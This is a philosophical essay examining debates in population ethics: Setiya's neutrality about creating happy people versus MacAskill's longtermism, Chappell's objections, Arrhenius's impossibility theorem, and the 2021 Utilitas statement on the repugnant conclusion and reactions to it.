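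If both reactions are right, being glad that someone exists is not good evidence that their birth was the better option, because in this case it was the worse one. Thomas Nagel makes a parallel point about prenatal screening in the London Review of Books. A woman can know that she would love a disabled child and would be unable to regret the birth, but this doesn't settle what she has reason to do while pregnant. Nagel sees "a painful clash of perspectives here, but no inconsistency".

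This is a good reply to the argument from nephews and nieces, but it is not an argument for neutrality. The patient is choosing which of two children to have. MacAskill can agree that a parent's love is little evidence of which choice was better and still hold that having either child would be better than having none.

City Journal's question needs a different kind of answer, and the philosopher Johann Frick, who also defends neutrality, has suggested one. It matters that we keep our promises, but nobody makes promises in order to increase the number of kept ones. Perhaps wellbeing matters in a similar way, as something we owe to people if they exist. The comparison would also explain why creating a miserable person is bad although creating a happy one is neutral, since a broken promise is worse than no promise. MacAskill argues that whatever makes creating a miserable person bad should make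 creating a happy one good, but promises are at least a counterexample to that pattern of reasoning.

Finally, MacAskill cites a 2022 study in *Cognition*, which found that people generally think it good to create happy people as well as bad to create unhappy ones. Hyde is too quick to dismiss this on the grounds that no moral conclusion follows from facts about what people think. Setiya calls MacAskill's claims counterintuitive, so it matters whether most people share Setiya's intuition. The finding is hardly decisive, because it is difficult to picture a happy child without also picturing happy parents, but it counts against treating neutrality as common sense.

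### The 99 percent case

Setiya's 99 percent comparison comes from the final pages of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, where both disasters are nuclear wars, according to The New York Review of Books. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars mattered far more than the difference between peace and the first war.

Setiya finds the opposite reaction natural, and neutrality seems to support it. If the absence of 8 trillion later people counts for nothing, the comparison depends on the deaths, and the 7.92 billion in the first war are 99 times the 80 million that the second war adds.

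But this calculation enters the later people as a zero, which amounts to saying that a world with them is exactly as good as one without them. Broome's argument refutes that version of neutrality. On the parity version, the result is much stranger. Suppose the last 80 million people have lives worth 30 if the war kills them and 60 if they survive:

| Outcome | Last 80 million | 8 trillion later people |
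|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 30 | do not exist |
| Survival | 60 | 50 |
| Better future | 30 | 90 |

The better future differs from extinction only by the addition of happy people, so neutrality implies that it is neither better nor worse than extinction. The better future is better than survival, because the same people exist in both, and trillions of people gain 40 each while 80 million lose 30 each. If survival were better than extinction, the better future would also be better than extinction, which neutrality rules out. So survival is not better than extinction, even though extinction kills another 80 million people.

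Setiya surely doesn't believe this. He could say that we owe it to the 80 million to save them whatever the ranking, or that extinction is bad for some further reason, such as the end of the human story. Both replies are reasonable. But parity alone does not support the common reaction to the case, and makes it harder to explain why the second war is worse at all.

### Chappell's objections

Chappell complains that Setiya mentions no drawbacks of neutrality and so leaves readers with the impression that it has none. He says it puts utopia on a par with a barren rock, and implies that a good enough party for people alive now could outweigh the extinction of everyone who would have come later. For readers who don't mind this because they would be at the party, he suggests imagining Cleopatra making the decision, long before they were born.

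The party objection also works best against the version of neutrality that gives extra people zero value. On the parity version, the party isn't better than the future. If it were, it would also be better than a future in which we have the party and later people are somewhat less happy, and neutrality rules that out. The party and the future are only on a par, which Chappell would presumably find almost as bad.

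Several people objected in the discussion below his post. One suspected that the example is persuasive because we disapprove of frivolity. If we replace the party with people's freedom, their time with their families or their lives, it no longer seems obvious that enough additional happy people could make up for the loss. Chappell agreed that morality doesn't demand such sacrifices, but explained this by our right to favor ourselves. We may keep our organs, he said, but the people who need them still matter. The commenter answered that those people exist and have needs, whereas people who are never conceived do not. Another commenter pointed out that a right to favor ourselves doesn't explain cases where the people who suffer also live in the far future. That seems correct, so Chappell's explanation covers only some of the cases that make neutrality attractive.

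Another commenter objected to the word "extinguish", which Chappell had used for the party case. When the last members of a family decide against having children, we would not normally say they are extinguishing anyone. Most people also want humanity to continue, since much of what they do (planting trees, contributing to science) makes more sense if others come after them. Someone who accepts neutrality can count that as a reason to have a future. Neutrality's implication about the barren rock is straightforward only in a world where nobody cares what comes next. As for Cleopatra, we find it hard to imagine never having existed without imagining that we have lost something. Someone can enjoy being alive and still not mind the thought that an earlier generation might have chosen to be the last. Chappell replied that he was appealing to our gladness at having come into existence, not to a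 fear of losing it. But if Setiya is right about welcoming people once they are born, that gladness doesn't show that our births made the world better.

Chappell also objects that neutrality lacks what might have been its main attraction, because it leaves utopia on a par with Parfit's Z when different people live in each. A supporter of the total view could get the same result by adopting a limited critical range, while still holding that excellent lives make the world better. This is probably his best point, because it means that the repugnance of Z is not a reason to prefer neutrality to its rivals.

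His last objection is that neutrality has no plausible counterpart within a single life, where it would imply that an early death is harmless. A commenter proposed as a counterpart that new desires are neutral, so we don't benefit people by frustrating all their desires and giving them new ones that are easier to satisfy. Chappell answered that, on that view, a depressed teenager who briefly lost all desires might just as well die, despite the happy life ahead. The commenter doubted that the teenager could lose all desires, since people keep theirs even in dreamless sleep. Setiya could reply more simply that a teenager who dies loses the years ahead, while someone who is never conceived loses nothing.

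## The 2021 statement and where Setiya stands

Sixteen months before Setiya's review appeared, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers had argued that the repugnant conclusion is not enough to sink a theory. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a short statement in the journal Utilitas, agreed on three claims:

1. The fact that a theory implies the repugnant conclusion does not suffice to show that the theory is inadequate. In other words, a minimally adequate theory need not avoid it.
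2. Many plausible principles lead to the conclusion, but this is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent.
3. Other properties of a theory matter too, and may prove decisive.

MacAskill signed the 2021 statement, as did his fellow longtermists Toby Ord and Hilary Greaves, and John Broome, whose argument against neutrality MacAskill uses. Setiya did not sign it.

The signatories neither endorsed nor opposed the repugnant conclusion, the total view or any population policy. Some think the conclusion is true, others are unsure or think it would be no great problem if true, and a few think it makes no sense. They also took no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is *desirable* in a theory.

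### The reasons they gave

Zuber and colleagues list five arguments. Each author accepts at least one, and some reject others. Nobody could consistently accept all five, because the repugnant conclusion is probably true according to one and ill-defined according to another.

The first argument is that our intuition about the case may be unreliable. We have no feel for very large numbers, and we are bad at judging what many small amounts add up to. We may also imagine ourselves as members of the two populations and prefer the one where we would be better off. Finally, we may hear "barely worth living" as a description of a bad life, though a life that is even barely worth living is good for the person who has it. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2023), seems to make this mistake in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, where he takes the total view to recommend creating children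 who will have "a miserable life", provided they don't regret being born.

These doubts are less of a problem for the premises of the mere addition argument, which seem about as plausible for twenty people as for twenty billion. That gives us some reason to trust the premises over the reaction to Z. But the doubts don't show that the reaction is wrong, and someone who corrects for all four biases may still find Z worse.

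A different argument, which the signatories trace to Broome's work, is that we may have no concept of a life worth living until we settle which lives make a population better. If so, we can't use the repugnant conclusion to choose between theories, because we need a theory to know which lives the conclusion is about.

The argument closest to Setiya's position concerns person-affecting views, which evaluate outcomes by how they affect particular people. If A and Z contain different people, and a life barely worth living is the best that anyone in Z could have had, such a view may give no reason to prefer A. A later defender of longtermism guessed that all the signatories probably reject neutrality, but nothing in the statement supports this, and someone who accepts neutrality could have signed it because of the person-affecting argument.

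### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

The signatories also suggest that we can read the impossibility theorems of population ethics as arguments *for* the repugnant conclusion. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several. One of the best known uses five conditions:

| Condition | Content |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian dominance | If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better. |
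| General non-extreme priority | For some number *n*, raising *n* people from barely good lives to excellent ones makes up for a slight loss to one other person. |
| Non-elitism | A slight loss to one better-off person can be made up for by raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level. |
| Weak non-sadism | There is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of good lives instead is at least as good. |
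| Weak quality addition | Adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives plus any number of barely good ones. |

Arrhenius proved that no transitive ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. The total view violates the last, because enough barely good lives outweigh any fixed number of terrible ones. The critical-level view violates weak non-sadism, because it implies the sadistic conclusion.

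Setiya's appeal to parity doesn't exempt him, because the theorem does not assume that every pair of outcomes can be ranked. His view also violates weak non-sadism. Suppose adding two people at 2 were at least as good as adding one person at −2. Starting from the two people at 2, we could lower one to −2 and raise the other to 7, which increases the total. The result would then be at least as good as adding the person at −2 alone. But it differs from that only by an extra happy person, who is supposed to leave the two outcomes on a par. So neutrality can't rank the two good lives as at least as good as the one bad life. (Someone who objects to the inequality can add more people and give them bigger gains.)

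Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) write in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that theorems like this one appear to show that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false. If only a consistent set of beliefs can be justified, this seems to threaten ethics in general, and the second of the three agreed claims is a response to that threat. The response seems right, since an inconsistent set of beliefs must contain at least one false belief but may also contain many true ones.

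The theorem doesn't show which belief we should give up. Hyde (2023) makes this point against MacAskill in *The Problem with Longtermism*. On Hyde's account, MacAskill's only reason for accepting the repugnant conclusion is that its premises are "close to indisputable". Hyde replies that the mere addition argument is a paradox precisely because its premises are so hard to dispute. He is right that strong premises alone don't settle the matter, because the denial of the conclusion also seems strong. But MacAskill can reasonably say that he finds the premises more certain than the denial, and then he has to accept the conclusion. The signatories quote a similar late remark by Parfit, that we can't justifiably reject strong arguments "merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". They admit that Parfit might never have agreed with their three claims.

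### Do all theories imply something repugnant?

Budolfson and Spears, who both signed the statement, make the more ambitious argument that every plausible axiology implies some version of the repugnant conclusion, including those meant to avoid it. They say philosophers have missed this by comparing A and Z in isolation. If we add each population to a group of people the choice doesn't affect, such as everyone who lived in the past, the same kind of result reappears.

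The average view makes a good example. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived, at an average of −10, and we can add either Parfit's A or a version of Z:

| Added population | Total, past included | Average, past included |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion at 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 trillion at 1 | 1 trillion | about 0.5 |

The average view favors the two trillion barely good lives because they do more to dilute the bad ones. This looks no less repugnant than the original case.

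The critical-level view needs a different example. If the critical level is 10, adding ten billion people at 100 contributes 900 billion, while giving two trillion existing people one extra unit each contributes 2 trillion, so the view favors the tiny gains. But this is much less disturbing, since the people who gain exist either way. Counting more cases as versions of the repugnant conclusion makes it easier to prove that every theory implies one, but it also makes it matter less that a theory does.

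Someone could also avoid these results by holding that nothing is good except as a way of reducing what is bad. Defenders say such views escape the problem, or at least face milder versions of it. Most people would find these views worse than the results they are meant to avoid, for the reason Parfit gave when he discussed the painless destruction of all life.

If Budolfson and Spears are right, every theory leads to some version of the conclusion, so avoiding every version can't be a requirement or help us choose between theories. But theories may still fail this test to different degrees. The average view leads to a version of the conclusion only when the unaffected people are badly off, whereas on the total view Z is better whatever the unaffected people's lives are like. I see no reason to ignore this difference.

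### Does it matter in practice?

The signatories also argue that a theory can imply the repugnant conclusion without ever recommending anything repugnant in a choice we will face. Budolfson and Spears defend this for climate policy. Even if birth and death rates moved to replacement levels at once, which no policy could bring about, there would be about nine billion people in 2050 instead of ten billion. Emissions would be only 10 percent lower, and many scientists think they should be close to zero by then. And if climate change affects how many people will live, every plausible axiology still recommends cutting emissions about as fast as politics allows. They conclude that uncertainty about population ethics is not an important problem for policy.

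This is hard to reconcile with the end of the statement, where the same two authors join the others in calling population ethics an "essential foundation" for decisions that affect the world's future population. It also doesn't apply to the risk of extinction. In Setiya's example, the value of reducing that risk depends almost entirely on how much weight we give to creating lives. MacAskill expects those future lives to be good, so he can deny that his advice is repugnant in Parfit's sense, but he can't say that the choice of axiology makes no practical difference.

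### How strong is Setiya's objection?

Someone who says that the repugnant conclusion is a problem for the total view could mean any of the following:

- **It disqualifies the theory.** No theory that implies the conclusion is adequate, whatever its other merits.
- **It counts heavily against the theory.** The theory could still be the best available if every alternative had worse implications.
- **It counts for little.** We should probably revise the intuition instead. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) argues for this, ranking the intuition "among the best candidates" for revision.

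The statement denies only that implying the repugnant conclusion is enough to make a theory inadequate. A signatory could still think that the conclusion is terrible to have to believe, and even that it is the main reason to prefer another theory, as long as they reach that preference by comparing the theories. Hyde blurs this when he reports MacAskill as announcing that implying the conclusion is not an inadequacy.

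Setiya's position on this scale has to be inferred from his review, which discusses MacAskill's book and not the statement. Chappell says that Setiya dismisses the total view swiftly and mentions no drawbacks of neutrality. On that description, Setiya seems to treat the repugnant conclusion as disqualifying, since someone who thought it merely a weighty objection ought to look at the drawbacks of the alternatives.

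The rest of what Setiya wrote fits the more moderate reading better. He has an alternative and defends it against Broome's argument before relying on it. His conclusion is also conditional, since he says that the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake if neutrality is right. He doesn't treat a counterintuitive implication as decisive, either. He calls utilitarianism "a radically counterintuitive moral view", then immediately asks whether adding up well-being might still be a vital part of ethics.

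The text supports the second reading, though not conclusively, because a few sentences in a book review are compatible with either. On that reading, Setiya can accept all three agreed claims and still reject the total view. He would then disagree with MacAskill about how much weight the intuition deserves and whether neutrality is a better theory once we count its drawbacks as well.

### Can one cost refute a theory?

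Chappell objects partly to the review's method. When every available view has drawbacks, he says, we can't refute one just by pointing to a drawback. We have to propose an alternative and show that it is less bad. He also thinks that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove this requirement, because every sensible moral theory includes some duty to help others and so needs an account of what helps. Someone who declines to give one may look better, but only because they have avoided the question.

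This is correct, but some implications are so bad that we can reject a theory before we have found a good replacement. For example, we can reject the average view because of Hell Three without having a complete population axiology. Chappell could accept this, since rejecting the average view requires only that some other theory be less bad, and almost all of them are.

A reply on the same online forum goes further and argues that these puzzles do not arise for everyone. Its author accepts that some worlds are better than others, but sees no reason to believe in a single ranking by overall welfare that applies in every context. The theorems assume such a ranking, and some also assume that welfare can always change in small steps. The author adds that nobody has shown how the bars in Parfit's diagrams correspond to societies we can imagine. Without that correspondence, a person who judges worlds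 one description at a time has not contradicted himself.

Chappell replied that this amounts to giving up on moral theory and settling for a procedure we are happy to follow. *Population Ethics Without Axiology* takes a similar approach more systematically. It aims to replace the standard method, in which philosophers first look for a theory of what is intrinsically valuable and only then ask whether ethics contains anything else.

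The forum reply works better against Arrhenius than against Parfit. Arrhenius's theorem has conditions that cover any population, and someone can refuse to hold opinions that general. But the first round of the mere addition argument needs only three worlds, and Parfit described one of them concretely, with an ocean that nobody has crossed. It is inconsistent to think that A is better than B, that B is better than A+, and that A+ is no worse than A, even for someone who doesn't rank every possible population.

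Setiya's view that morality rests on our common humanity seems to support the forum reply. City Journal notes that some philosophers take ethics to be more about actions, intentions and character than about states of affairs. If moral knowledge comes from our shared nature, we shouldn't be surprised if it doesn't include a definite judgment about 21 quadrillion people listening to muzak.

Setiya's argument against MacAskill, however, does compare outcomes, since he says that having a child is *on a par* with not having one. That exposes him to Chappell's demand, because we can ask what follows from the comparison and whether we can live with it. To use the forum reply, he would have to say instead that the question of which outcome is better has no clear sense outside a particular choice. That change might help him, since it would also undercut MacAskill's claim that a larger future is better.

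### Reactions to the statement

When Dean Spears announced the statement online in April 2021, several readers objected to its form. One agreed with every claim in it but thought publishing it was inappropriate, because it was close to a petition and philosophers should persuade each other with arguments. He asked how anyone could know that thirty equally prominent people wouldn't sign a statement saying the opposite. Another considered it an appeal to authority, and a third complained that it told the field what to stop doing without showing what better work would look like.

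Spears replied that the statement takes the substantive position that a theory can be adequate without avoiding the conclusion, and is not just a request for less attention to the topic. He pointed out that economists have always worked on population ethics alongside philosophers, and that joint statements are common in fields such as medicine and climate research. Other readers defended it as a useful summary of neglected arguments. One added that the authors could hardly have published the same points as an ordinary paper, because others had already made them, in some cases decades earlier.

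The critics are right that the signatures are weak evidence. Nobody surveyed the field, and because the signatories reached their agreement by different routes, the list doesn't show how many of them accept any particular argument. But the signatures do show that serious people think theories with this implication could be correct, which is useful to know when the subject's founder called the implication "repugnant" in naming the problem. Judging whether they are right requires examining the five arguments.

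By May 2026, Scopus, a database of academic publications, listed 41 citations of Zuber and colleagues. Since the 2021 statement, Spears has turned to a more practical case for people. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Making the Case for People*, he and the economist Michael Geruso argue in their 2025 book *After the Spike* that persistently low birth rates will leave the world with too few people, though they don't call for large families or propose specific policies.

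Two other signatories, MacAskill and Christian Tarsney, presented an axiology in April 2026 that is designed partly to avoid the repugnant conclusion. This is consistent with the statement they signed, since they had agreed only that a theory could be adequate without avoiding it.
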